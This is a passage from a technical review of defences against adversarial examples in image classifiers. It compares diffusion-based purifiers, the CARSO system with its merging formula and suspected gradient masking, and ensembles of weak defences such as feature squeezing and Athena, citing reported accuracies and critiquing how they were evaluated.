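Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, found a larger effect in a different purifier, which hides small patches of the image at random and fills them in with a GAN-based network. Under a 1,000-step PGD attack that did not use the purifier's true gradient, an ordinary classifier behind it had 0.00% accuracy. Accuracy was 67.97% when the purifier also added random noise before hiding the patches. The choice of patches was already random, so randomness by itself was evidently not enough. The noise covers the whole perturbation, whereas hiding a quarter of the image leaves most of it untouched.

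Noise can also make measured robustness too high or too low. Random variation can mislead AutoAttack's automatic choice of step size. In tests by Li and colleagues using full gradients and averaging, DiffPure had a robust accuracy of 62.70% under AutoAttack but 42.2% under plain PGD with the same averaging. In the other direction, DiffAttack, an earlier method, had reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for continuous diffusion. When Du and colleagues ran it and purified each final image 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn that some tests count an attack as successful the first time a purified image is misclassified, even if the same image would usually be classified correctly.

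Averaging over many purified copies removes most of this luck. In three attacks on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification per image, and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50. Averaging also makes the more common answer for each image more likely. On the full set of 510 images, it raised clean accuracy from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered robust accuracy by about three percentage points, because images that had failed in most runs now failed reliably.

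None of these tests isolates the effect of unpredictability, because neither Li and colleagues nor Du and colleagues tried an attacker who knows the exact noise in each run. Still, adversarial training normally produces a classifier with no randomness, so a diffusion purifier could add some.

### COUP, LightPure and AToP with robust classifiers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, reported the most specific gain from such a stack. Their purifier, COUP, tries to prevent the error in which denoising turns a picture into a clear example of the wrong class. It leaves out the first step of DiffPure and runs only the backward process, which adds some noise of its own. At each step it moves the image in the direction

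∇ₓ log p(x) + λ · ∇ₓ log max_y p(y | x)

The first term comes from the diffusion model and points towards more plausible pictures. The second comes from the classifier and points towards higher confidence in the class it currently rates most likely. This second term keeps the image away from the class boundary, where a little noise could change the label. Zhang and colleagues tried this on two overlapping classes on a line, centred at −0.5 and 0.5, running the process 100,000 times from a starting point of 0.2. The guidance made the point less likely to cross into the other class, unless the classifier was very unreliable.

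The second term works much like the anti-adversary layer, which could not correct any errors because it only reinforced the classifier's existing answer. COUP can correct errors because the diffusion term and the noise may move the image back across the boundary. But when an attack has made the wrong class the most likely, the guidance works against the correction.

With an ordinary classifier, COUP kept 73.05% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the 70.64% reported for DiffPure. Zhang and colleagues then put COUP in front of a robust classifier trained with Wang and colleagues' method. Robust accuracy rose from 70.90% to 77.15% under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. This was probably the classifier trained against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, which had 92.44% clean accuracy, though the paper's wording is not entirely clear.

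The gain is 6.25 points over the robust classifier alone, but only about four points over COUP with an ordinary classifier. The second gain may be even smaller, because COUP's 73.05% was measured under the full AutoAttack, and COUP would score at least as high under any one of the component attacks. On 512 images, each figure has a sampling error of about two points.

The attack is a bigger problem. Zhang and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together, but they computed the gradient with the adjoint method, as Nie and colleagues had for DiffPure. Attacks with exact gradients later cut DiffPure's reported accuracy by more than 25 points, and a loss of 6.25 points would cancel COUP's gain. The loss might be smaller for a stack, because a robust classifier tolerates some of the perturbation that gets through the purifier. But a different guided version of DiffPure, which steers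 the process towards the input image, gives reason for caution. Zhang and colleagues list it at 76.22% under BPDA, while Li and colleagues measured 22.07% with full gradients, about 20 points below plain DiffPure.

It is also unclear whether COUP's output stays within the range of changes that the robust classifier can handle. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on how far the purifier moves an image, and the bound grows with the number of steps. At their setting, the bound's noise term alone corresponds to typical changes of about 43/255 per pixel, so the bound does not guarantee that the output stays within 8/255 of the original. COUP is also slow, taking 7.7 seconds to process and classify one CIFAR-10 image, more than a thousand times as long as the classifier alone.

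*LightPure* (Khalili, Bright and colleagues, 2024) introduced a purifier for cameras on robots, drones and cars. It adds noise to the image, and a GAN-based generator removes the noise in a single pass. On a small embedded computer, it ran about ten times as fast as DiffPure. Putting it in front of an adversarially trained classifier slightly raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered clean accuracy.

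They tested this stack only with what they call a gray-box attack, which they define in two ways. One definition matches a purifier-blind attack, and in the other the attacker knows the design of both parts but computes the attack on a different classifier. Neither is an end-to-end attack on the actual stack. They did use full gradients against LightPure with an ordinary classifier, so they could have run an end-to-end attack on this stack too.

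Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they put their AToP purifier in front of an adversarially trained ResNet-18. Robust accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell. Their experiments on that network used BPDA.

Three purifiers improved a robust classifier, but the attacks in all three tests ignored or approximated the purifier's gradient. Li and colleagues and Du and colleagues used exact gradients but did not test an adversarially trained classifier behind a purifier. AID-Purifier's gain became a loss when Croce and colleagues attacked it end to end, so the gains reported here are weak evidence that a diffusion purifier makes a robust classifier more secure.

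### Training the purifier on attacks

Another way to combine the two ideas is to apply adversarial training to the purifier and leave the classifier alone. In AToP, the weights of the classifier f stay fixed while training adjusts those of the purifier g to minimise

L_restore + λ · max over δ of L( f(g(x + δ)), y )

The first term rewards a realistic picture close to the original, and the second rewards one that the classifier labels correctly even under attack. Lin and colleagues used λ = 0.1 and found δ during training with the single-step FGSM. On CIFAR-10, this training raised one purifier's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.57% to 72.85%, and another's from 44.73% to 59.18%. Both purifiers are random, and AutoAttack's estimate of DiffPure's robustness was about 20 points too high, so the final figures are probably too high as well. The increases are less likely to be a product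 of the attack's weakness, since the same attack was used before and after training.

Lin and colleagues used GAN-based and autoencoder purifiers because diffusion was too slow. Generating 1,000 images and fine-tuning on them took 144 minutes with a diffusion model and 62 seconds with a GAN. They studied diffusion in a separate paper.

Li and colleagues made this kind of training practical for diffusion with ADBM, the Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model. It corrects a mismatch in DiffPure. Writing the attacked image as x + δ, the noisy image is

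x_T = √ᾱ · x + √(1 − ᾱ) · ( z + √(ᾱ / (1 − ᾱ)) · δ )

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict only z. If it predicted z perfectly, subtracting that prediction would return x + δ, which still contains the attack. ADBM trains the network to predict everything in the large brackets, so subtracting the prediction returns x. At lower noise levels, training reduces the share of δ, so the perturbation disappears gradually along with the noise.

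To find δ, Li and colleagues attacked the purifier and classifier together with three steps of PGD. They drew the noise once per training step and kept it fixed, so they didn't need to average over many draws. Removing either the fixed noise or the classifier from the attack eliminated nearly all of ADBM's advantage.

With full gradients, robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 was 47.7% for ADBM and 42.2% for DiffPure. ADBM was about as accurate as DiffPure on clean images, and with a single denoising step it classified an image in 0.06 seconds. It also worked with classifiers not used in its training. Across three types of attack, its average accuracy with a new classifier was 52.9%, against 53.1% for a version trained on that classifier. Its speed and ability to work with new classifiers make ADBM a convenient add-on, but Li and colleagues never put it in front of an adversarially trained model.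 With an ordinary classifier, it is 23 points behind the best robust model in their comparison.

### Protection against other types of attack

The strongest argument for combining the two defences is that they fail against different attacks. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist one kind of perturbation, usually one with a limit on the change to each pixel value (an ℓ∞ limit). An ℓ2 limit restricts the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ1 limit restricts the sum of their absolute values. A DiffPure-type diffusion purifier learns only from clean images and noise, so its training is not specific to any of the three limits.

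Training at 8/255 does not cover the large changes to individual colour values that an ℓ1 attack can make, even when the attack's total change is smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ1 size of about 96 and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7. Li and colleagues set lower limits for their other attacks, 12 for ℓ1 and 1 for ℓ2. An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 12 can still concentrate the change on a few pixels, for example by switching 12 colour values from one extreme to the other.

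The table gives the accuracies from their tests in per cent. On ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the perturbation limits were 4/255 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 75 for ℓ1. Adversarial training had used only ℓ∞ attacks.

| Data set | Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | 93.25 | 70.72 | 28.98 | 8.48 |
| | DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 60.8 | 44.3 |
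| | ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial training | 79.5 | 50.3 | 23.8 | 3.9 |
| | DiffPure | 77.3 | 22.2 | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| | ADBM | 79.5 | 25.2 | 61.3 | 58.6 |

The robust classifiers are more than 20 points more accurate than the purifiers against the attack they trained on, but far less accurate against the other two. An attacker who can choose among the three would use ℓ1 against the robust CIFAR-10 model, leaving it with at most 8.48% accuracy, and ℓ∞ against ADBM, leaving it with 47.7%. The comparison may make the purifiers look somewhat better than they are, because Li and colleagues used AutoAttack on the robust classifiers and PGD with averaging on the purifiers. PGD was the strongest attack they found for DiffPure. A stronger one may exist, but it would have to be far stronger to close the 36-point gap under ℓ1.

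Training the classifier on several attacks at once is a less effective remedy. Lin and colleagues quote results for a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and StAdv attacks. StAdv shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their colours. Training on ℓ∞ attacks alone gave accuracies of 49.0% under ℓ∞, 19.2% under ℓ2 and 4.8% under StAdv. Training on all three gave 25.7%, 30.5% and 40.0%. The lowest accuracy rose from 4.8% to 25.7%, but accuracy under ℓ∞ fell by almost half.

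A purifier also helps more when the attacker can only send images and see the answers. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack with 5,000 search steps left the robust classifier at 76.30% accuracy and DiffPure with an ordinary classifier at 90.53%. Random answers probably make it hard for the attacker to tell whether a small change has helped.

To combine these strengths, a stack would have to match the robust classifier under ℓ∞ attacks and the purifier under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. With DiffPure as the purifier, this requires CIFAR-10 accuracy of about 71% under ℓ∞, 61% under ℓ2 and 44% under ℓ1. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 targets look easier because the robust classifier alone is so weak there that almost any working purifier should improve on it. Earlier add-ons failed to meet the ℓ∞ target. Developers therefore have little reason to add a diffusion purifier if they expect only ℓ∞ attacks, but they have a reasonable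 case for testing one if they expect several kinds of attack.

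## CARSO: a purifier that reads the classifier's internal activity

COUP, LightPure and AToP were separate purifiers placed in front of a finished robust classifier. Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi (2023) proposed a closer combination, CARSO, in *Carefully Blending Adversarial Training, Purification, and Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness*. Its purifier works from the activity that the picture causes inside an adversarially trained classifier. The final version appeared in a journal in 2025 as *Blending adversarial training and representation-conditional purification via aggregation improves adversarial robustness*.

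On CIFAR-100, CARSO's reported robust accuracy is 66.65% under an end-to-end attack, 24 points above the best adversarially trained network. But almost all of this depends on the formula that merges the system's outputs, and that formula may prevent the attack from getting useful gradients.

### Redrawing a picture from the classifier's activity

CARSO classifies an image in four steps:

1. The image passes through an adversarially trained classifier f. CARSO ignores the label and records the outputs of 26 layers.
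2. Small networks compress these outputs into a list of 512 numbers, c.
3. A decoder receives c and a list of random numbers z, and draws a picture. It does this eight times with the same c and a fresh z each time.
4. The same classifier f scores the eight pictures, and a formula merges the scores into one answer.

The classifier is a Wide-ResNet-28-10 that other researchers had already trained, and its weights stay fixed. The classifier runs nine times per image, once in the first step and eight times in the last.

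The purifier is a conditional variational autoencoder. A variational autoencoder learns to compress an image into a short random code and rebuild the image from it. In the conditional kind, the decoder also receives extra information, here c. During training, an encoder produces the code z from the input image and c, and the decoder learns to reconstruct the clean original. A penalty keeps the codes close to random noise, so at test time CARSO can discard the encoder and draw z at random. The decoder's only information about the image then comes from the classifier's activity.

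Ballarin and colleagues trained the purifier on a mixture of clean and attacked images, with the clean version as the target in both cases. They computed the attacks on the classifier alone, using FGSM and PGD at two strengths each. In early trials on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, they had used only PGD, and the purifier did poorly on clean images and remained vulnerable to FGSM and to smaller perturbations. Attacked images made up half of each batch for CIFAR-10, 15% for CIFAR-100 and 1% for TinyImageNet.

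Gu and Rigazio found that a good denoiser can make the whole system more vulnerable, and Ballarin and colleagues try to avoid this by tightly integrating the purifier and the classifier. The purifier starts from a robust classifier's internal activity on the image and produces several candidates instead of one. The merging formula is meant to stop an attacker from succeeding by corrupting a few of them. They also chose an autoencoder over a more capable diffusion model so that an attack could follow the gradient through every step.

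CARSO removes one weakness of AID-Purifier, whose corrections could add to the attacker's changes. The decoder generates a new image, so no pixel of the attacked image reaches the final classification. But nothing limits how far the new image can be from the original. If the attack fools the classifier in the first step, the activity in the classifier's later layers will indicate the wrong class, and the decoder may generate a convincing example of that class. Training on attacked images is supposed to teach the decoder to correct such errors, but those attacks did not target the decoder.

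### Large gains, with a cost on clean images

Ballarin and colleagues tested the base classifiers with the standard version of AutoAttack and attacked CARSO end to end with the version for randomised defences. The limit ε was 8/255 throughout. The last two columns, calculated from their figures, give the share of correctly classified clean images that the system gets wrong under attack.

| Data set | Clean, base | Clean, CARSO | Robust, base | Robust, CARSO | Lost to attack, base | Lost to attack, CARSO |
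|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.16% | 86.86% | 67.73% | 76.13% | 27% | 12% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.85% | 68.06% | 39.18% | 66.65% | 47% | 2% |
| TinyImageNet | 65.19% | 56.32% | 31.30% | 53.56% | 52% | 5% |

The CIFAR-10 result is 2.4 points above that of the best adversarially trained network (73.71%), which is much larger than CARSO's classifier. CARSO also improved weaker base models. On CIFAR-10, it raised the robust accuracy of one from 60.75% to 70.70% and of another from 62.80% to 73.35%. On CIFAR-100, it raised the robust accuracy of a weaker model from 32.06% to 55.80%.

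CARSO lowers clean accuracy by between five and nine points. By the break-even formula, it reduces the total number of mistakes if attackers tamper with at least 39% of inputs on CIFAR-10, 17% on CIFAR-100 or 28% on TinyImageNet. Ballarin and colleagues blame part of the loss in clean accuracy on the autoencoder and suggest a diffusion model might do better.

They also attacked the CIFAR-10 system with 200 steps of PGD, using 20 gradients per step. Accuracy was 76.89%, slightly higher than under AutoAttack. In contrast, the accuracy of a diffusion purifier by Lin and colleagues fell from 78.12% under AutoAttack to 66.41% under this kind of PGD. CARSO's similar results under the two attacks are somewhat reassuring, but both attacks follow the gradient of the same merged output, so both could fail if the merging formula spoils that gradient.

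The last column of the table shows that CARSO loses 12% of its correct answers under attack on CIFAR-10 but only 2% on CIFAR-100. This is strange. The base classifier loses a larger share on the harder data sets, as expected, because it has more classes to confuse and its predictions are less confident. It is hard to see why an attack on CARSO should do so much less damage with a hundred classes than with ten. An attack that works badly on the harder data sets would produce the same figures.

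### Replacing the robust classifier with an ordinary one

CARSO uses the classifier twice, once to supply the internal activity that the purifier reads and once to label the redrawn pictures. To find out which use requires adversarial training, Ballarin and colleagues replaced the classifier in one or both places with one trained only on clean images. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

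| Supplies the activity | Labels the pictures | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 73.14% / 70.70% | 43.95% / 40.32% | not reported |
| Robust | Ordinary | 67.43% / far below 70.70% | 43.73% / far below 40.32% | not reported |
| Ordinary | Robust | 88.92% / 79.75% | 68.76% / 67.16% | 56.77% / 52.81% |
| Robust | Robust | 86.86% / 76.13% | 68.06% / 66.65% | 56.32% / 53.56% |

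The classifier that labels the redrawn pictures needs adversarial training. When an ordinary classifier labels them instead, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 73% or less. The redrawn pictures contain many small errors, and this result fits the earlier evidence that a purifier's mistakes affect robust classifiers less.

The classifier that supplies the activity apparently does not need adversarial training. On both CIFAR datasets, an ordinarily trained classifier gave higher clean and robust accuracy. Ballarin and colleagues still prefer an adversarially trained one because it did slightly better under attack on TinyImageNet, whose images are the most realistic of the three datasets. They also point out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on true robustness.

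This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the purifier benefits from a robust representation of the image. A perturbation of 8/255 can change the later-layer activations of an ordinary network almost arbitrarily. Those activations are part of the decoder's only source of information about the image, yet replacing the robust network with an ordinary one raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.6 points. The decoder may have learned to rely on the early layers, where a perturbation has had less chance to grow. Or the attack may never have properly exploited the weakness.

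The row with two ordinary classifiers is even more surprising. Only the purifier was trained on attacked images, yet the system loses just 2.4 points under attack on CIFAR-10. Its 70.70% would put it within about three points of the best adversarially trained network.

This row also gives the missing term for the interaction score, since it measures the purifier without a robust classifier. If we take the undefended network's robust accuracy as zero, the score on CIFAR-100 is 66.65 − 39.18 − 40.32 + 0 = −12.85. On CIFAR-10 it is −62.30, but the two parts are so strong alone there that even a perfect system would score −38. Ballarin and colleagues call their combination synergistic, and it does beat both of its parts. Strict synergy, however, would require a gain larger than the sum of the parts' separate gains, and in the published figures the gain is smaller because the parts' benefits overlap.

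### The merging formula

A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the softmax function raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. CARSO has eight sets of logits to merge. With l(i, k) for the logit of class i on picture k, the merged probability of class i is

P(i) = (1/Z) · ∏ₖ exp( exp( l(i, k) ) )

where the product runs over the eight pictures and Z makes the probabilities of all classes add up to 1. A product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum, so this is the same as

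P(i) = exp( S(i) ) / Z, with S(i) = Σₖ exp( l(i, k) )

CARSO exponentiates all the logits, sums the results for each class to get the totals S, and applies a softmax to S. It predicts the class with the largest total.

Ballarin and colleagues wanted a formula that an attacker could not sway by corrupting only a few of the pictures. They compare it with two common alternatives, averaging the logits and averaging the probabilities. Averaging the logits lets a single picture ruin the result. If seven pictures give the right class a logit of 8 and the attacker drives the eighth picture's logit to −100, the average is −5.5. In CARSO's formula, the eighth picture adds almost nothing to the total but cannot subtract from it, so the other seven keep their full effect.

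The protection only works in one direction, because an attacker can still raise the logit of a wrong class. Ballarin and colleagues accept that the formula puts no limit on this but argue that dividing by Z strongly counteracts it. But Z is the same for every class, so dividing by it cannot change which class is ranked first.

In fact, exponentiating the logits makes a single confident mistake much more powerful. Suppose seven pictures give the right class a logit of 8 and a wrong class 0, while the eighth gives the wrong class 10 and the right class 0:

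| Merging method | Right class | Wrong class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of logits | 7.0 | 1.25 | Right |
| Average of probabilities | about 0.87 | about 0.13 | Right |
| CARSO's totals S | 20,868 | 22,033 | Wrong |

One bad picture out of eight overrides the other seven under CARSO's formula, but not under either average. The formula therefore seems to protect less well against a few bad pictures than averaging probabilities, which limits each picture's contribution to one eighth of the result.

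### Robust accuracy without the formula

Ballarin and colleagues tested the formula by replacing it with each of the two averages and repeating the attack. They changed nothing else.

| Data set | Merging method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Average of logits | 86.88% | 0.86% |
| | Average of probabilities | 86.88% | 0.92% |
| | CARSO's formula | 86.86% | 76.13% |
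| CIFAR-100 | Average of logits | 68.08% | 4.36% |
| | Average of probabilities | 68.07% | 4.39% |
| | CARSO's formula | 68.06% | 66.65% |

They conclude that the formula is central to CARSO's robustness, and the purifier does not help without it. With averaged logits, the system keeps 0.86% accuracy under attack, while the base classifier alone keeps 67.73%. Adding the purifier to a robust model would then lower its accuracy under attack by 67 points, a far larger loss than Defense-GAN caused.

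The low figures are also the most trustworthy in the table, because each failure corresponds to an actual image, within 8/255 of the original, that the system misclassifies. So for about 99% of CIFAR-10 test images, there is a small perturbation that makes the decoder produce images whose averaged scores give a wrong answer.

The jump from 0.86% to 76.13% may mean either that the formula really recovers the right answer from bad pictures or that it prevents the attack from finding the images that would fool it.

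In CARSO's formula, the most confident of the eight answers determines the result. The formula could therefore get an image right where averaging got it wrong, if the attack produced mostly low-confidence wrong answers and one or two confident right ones. But an attacker who knows the formula would look for a confident wrong answer instead, and the example above shows that one may be enough.

The result for averaged probabilities is also evidence against the idea that a few bad pictures decide the outcome. If six of the eight pictures gave the right class a probability above two thirds, the average would be above one half and the right class would win whatever the other two did. The attack succeeded on about 99% of images, so it must usually have made the classifier wrong or unsure about at least three of the eight. It could not have targeted particular pictures, because CARSO draws new random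 numbers on every run. It had to find perturbations that make bad pictures likely in general, and combining the scores differently should not prevent many of these errors.

### How exponentiating twice can hide the gradient

The alternative is gradient masking. If an image gets a logit of 10 for the right class and 5 for the nearest wrong class, an ordinary softmax gives the wrong class a probability of about 0.7%. This probability is small, but it changes measurably when the attacker alters the image slightly, and the attack can follow that change.

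CARSO's formula first turns 10 and 5 into about 22,026 and 148. These differ by 21,878, so the softmax gives the wrong class a probability of e⁻²¹⁸⁷⁸, a decimal point followed by about 9,500 zeros. Computers usually use single precision, which cannot store a positive number below roughly 10⁻⁴⁵, so this is rounded to exactly zero. The probability of the right class becomes exactly 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow.

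This does not require large logits. If all eight pictures give the right class a logit of 3 and the wrong class a logit of 2, the totals are about 161 and 59. The wrong class then gets a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which is near the smallest positive number single precision can represent.

The best technical argument in CARSO's favour is that AutoAttack includes a second loss for very confident models. This loss divides the gap between the right class and the best wrong one by the gap between the highest and third-highest outputs, so multiplying all outputs by a thousand leaves it unchanged. Exponentiating the outputs does change it, but the loss should still work. With a third logit of 4, raising the wrong class's logit from 5 to 6 changes the loss by 0.17 on the plain logits and by 0.012 on the exponentiated ones. The slope is about 14 times weaker, but the attack uses only its sign. Saturation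 of the cross-entropy loss alone would therefore not raise CARSO's score.

This argument for CARSO assumes that the attack uses the totals S. If it uses the probabilities P, the softmax has already rounded them to 1 and 0, and the second loss is as flat as the first. Even when the attack uses the totals, the formula makes the gradient noisier. A picture whose top logit is three units higher than another's gets about 20 (e³) times as much weight. Each gradient may therefore mostly reflect one of the eight pictures, and the next run draws eight new ones.

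Ballarin and colleagues checked CARSO for gradient masking. Every step has a gradient, and AutoAttack's built-in diagnostics raised no warnings. They also tested whether the attack succeeds at a very large ε of 0.95, and accuracy fell to 4.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 0.0% on TinyImageNet, at or below random guessing.

A stack from *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* shows how much these checks matter. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of a fixed classifier and trained it for at most one pass over the data, with a very low learning rate. Every step in the stack had an ordinary gradient. They then attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 with several attacks. The robust classifiers in this table had been adversarially trained at the ε in the first column.

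| Training ε | Clean accuracy | After AutoAttack's gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Perturbations computed on the classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 90.6% | 56.4% | 32.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.8% | 82.6% | 60.8% | 43.6% |

The gradient attacks included a version of APGD with the scale-invariant loss, which barely helped the attacker. So a system can have a gradient at every step, resist both of AutoAttack's losses and still be easy to fool. When Boytsov and colleagues chose at random among three such stacks for each query, Square Attack stopped working too. With classifiers trained at 2/255, accuracy was 90.8% under AutoAttack's randomised version plus Square Attack, but 18.2% under perturbations computed using only the classifiers.

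Boytsov and colleagues also note that the randomised version of AutoAttack contains only gradient-based attacks. CARSO's headline figures come from that version, so they don't measure robustness to attacks that work without gradients.

The large-ε check, however, did expose the masking in their stack. The stack's accuracy fell slowly as ε grew and did not reach zero even at ε = 1, so CARSO passed a test that a badly masked system failed. This is evidence for CARSO, but not strong evidence about its accuracy at 8/255. At ε = 0.95, a random starting point destroys most of the picture, so the right class no longer dominates the totals and the softmax may not saturate in the same way. The attack can therefore succeed at ε = 0.95 and still get stuck at 8/255, where it stays near a clean image that CARSO classifies with great confidence.

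### A test that would decide between the two readings

A tester could settle most of this by feeding the version with CARSO's formula the images that fooled the version with averaged logits. Ballarin and colleagues did not try this experiment, which requires no training and no new attack because both versions use the same classifier, decoder and weights.

If CARSO's accuracy on these images is close to zero, its 76.13% comes from gradient masking, because the images lie within 8/255 of the originals and the original attack should have found them. Any result below 67.73% would mean that CARSO is less robust than its base classifier. A result near 76% would rule out the most obvious way around the formula, but other ways might still work. The tester should then run a full attack that uses CARSO's formula to compute the answer and averaged logits to compute the gradient, as in BPDA.

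The code and trained models for *CARSO* (Ballarin, Ansuini and Bortolussi, 2023) are public, but no independent re-evaluation seems to have appeared. Until one does, masking is the more likely explanation for most of the reported gain. The averaging results show that an attacker can control what the decoder produces, and the example with eight pictures shows that the formula gives little protection against such an attacker.

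## Combining many weak defences: two studies with opposite conclusions

CARSO and most of the earlier systems pair one purifier with one classifier. A developer could also combine several defences that are each too weak to use alone, in the hope that each stops attacks the others miss. Hwang and colleagues tried this on a small scale by running PixelDefend and AID-Purifier in sequence. In *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), He, Wei and colleagues attacked three such combinations and concluded that weak defences stay weak when combined. Meng, Su and colleagues replied in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* (2020) that a combination can work if it includes enough defences of enough different kinds. The conclusions differ mainly because the two groups tested against different attackers.

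### Three combinations against an informed attacker

He and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of every part. They looked for the smallest change that would get a wrong label past the defence, rather than measuring accuracy at a fixed ε. They measured this change as ℓ2 distortion, with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a combination is much stronger than its parts, fooling it should take a much larger change.

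Feature squeezing, a defence by Xu et al., simplifies an image in two ways, each meant to counter attacks the other misses. Rounding every colour value to a few levels removes small changes to many pixels. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, removes large changes to a few pixels. The classifier labels the original, rounded and smoothed images, and the system rejects the input if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, the detector was right on 99.74% of an even mix of clean and attacked images. An informed attacker needs an image whose three versions all get the same wrong label. He et al. searched for one using the gradients for the original and smoothed versions together. Rounding has no useful gradient, so they only checked the rounded version during the search.

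Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists relies on disagreement between classifiers. For each class, they recorded which other classes it was most often mistaken for under FGSM attacks. They trained one specialist on that group of classes and another on all the remaining classes, and added a generalist trained on every class. For the ten digits of MNIST, this makes 21 classifiers. An attack that fools the generalist should fail against some specialists, and the system can reject an image when the classifiers disagree. To attack this ensemble, He and colleagues picked a wrong digit at random and optimised the image against every classifier trained on that digit, until they all predicted it.

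The third combination used three detectors that separate groups had designed without each other in mind. Gong and colleagues trained a network to tell attacked images from clean ones. Metzen and colleagues did the same using the classifier's inner layers, and Feinman and colleagues measured how unusual the activity in the classifier's last hidden layer was. The combined system rejects an image if any detector flags it. He and colleagues merged the classifier and the detectors into one function with an extra class, "attacked", which the function outputs whenever a detector flags the image. An ordinary attack aimed at any other wrong class must therefore avoid all three detectors.

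The table gives the average distortion that the attacks needed:

| Combination | Data set | No defence | Strongest part | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (rounding) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (rounding) | 0.601 |
| Specialists | MNIST | 1.38 | not reported | 2.50 |
| Three detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not reported | 0.18 |

All three combinations were harder to fool than an undefended network, but not by much. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.601 is equivalent to changing every colour value by less than 3/255. The MNIST result is less clear-cut, because a distortion of 4.76 is equivalent to turning about 23 of the image's 784 pixels from black to white, which a person would probably notice. He et al. still call this distortion very small. It is also only 23% more than the attacker needed against rounding alone, and the median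 filter by itself barely raised the distortion.

The increase for the specialists may be partly an artefact. The baseline of 1.38 seems to come from attacks that could produce any wrong label, while the attack on the specialists had to produce a particular one, which is harder. An average distortion of 1.86 was enough when the target was a digit commonly confused with the true one under attack.

On CIFAR-10, the attack on the whole squeezing system needed less distortion than the attack on rounding alone, probably because the latter was inefficient. It used the gradient of a network without rounding and relied on happening to find images that still worked after rounding. The whole system can hardly be weaker than rounding alone, because nearly any image that gets past the combined detector also fools the classifier on the rounded version. Measured distortion, like measured robust accuracy,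 is only an upper bound on its value under the best attack.

### Athena: 72 transformations and a vote

Meng and colleagues' system, Athena, is an ensemble in which each member applies its own transformation to the image, then classifies it with a model trained on images transformed in the same way. For MNIST they built 72 members, using transformations including rotations, shifts, flips, added noise, denoising, filters, compression, coarser colours and segmentation. They compared five ways of reaching a final answer: picking a member at random, majority vote, a vote that counts each member's top two classes, averaging the probabilities and averaging the logits.

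Their MNIST results depend heavily on what the attacker knew:

| What the attacker knew | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 99.44% with majority vote, 98.91% for the undefended classifier |
| Only the undefended classifier | Over 75% under the strongest FGSM attack with the better voting rules, at most 50% under the strongest DeepFool attack with any rule |
| The system's answers to 50–1,000 queries | Over 70% with majority vote on 28 of 36 sets of attacked images |
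| Every member, but not the voting rule | 16% with majority vote |
| Every member and the voting rule | 6% with majority vote |

The gains were often very large against the attacker who knew only the undefended classifier. The strongest C&W attack reduced that classifier's accuracy to 12.78%, but the worst of the 72 members still scored 92.83%. This mostly shows that C&W perturbations are fragile, since a single transformation was enough to undo them.

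The informed attacker behind the 6% result made changes that were, on average, 85% as large as the image itself in ℓ2 norm. When the changes were limited to 40%, the attacked images fooled only about a tenth of the members, and the vote was still right more than 90% of the time. Meng and colleagues also report that a successful attack took about ten minutes per image and that a separate detector caught 89.8% of the attacked images.

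However, the attack Meng and colleagues used on Athena was not strong. It picked one member at random, took a single FGSM step against it, checked which members the new image fooled, then moved on to another member. A step against one member can undo progress against another. He and colleagues had instead optimised each image jointly against the generalist and all ten specialists that knew the chosen digit. Their average distortion was 2.50, less than 30% of the ℓ2 size of an MNIST digit, which is roughly 9. The two systems differ, so this does not prove that Athena would be as easy to fool, but it suggests that a joint attack would need much smaller changes than Meng and colleagues' attack.

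The detector is not much reassurance either, because the attack on Athena did not try to evade it. According to *ATHENA* (Meng, Su and colleagues, 2020), a revised version of the study, the detector comes from the code of Feinman and colleagues, whose detector was one of the three that He and colleagues had evaded.

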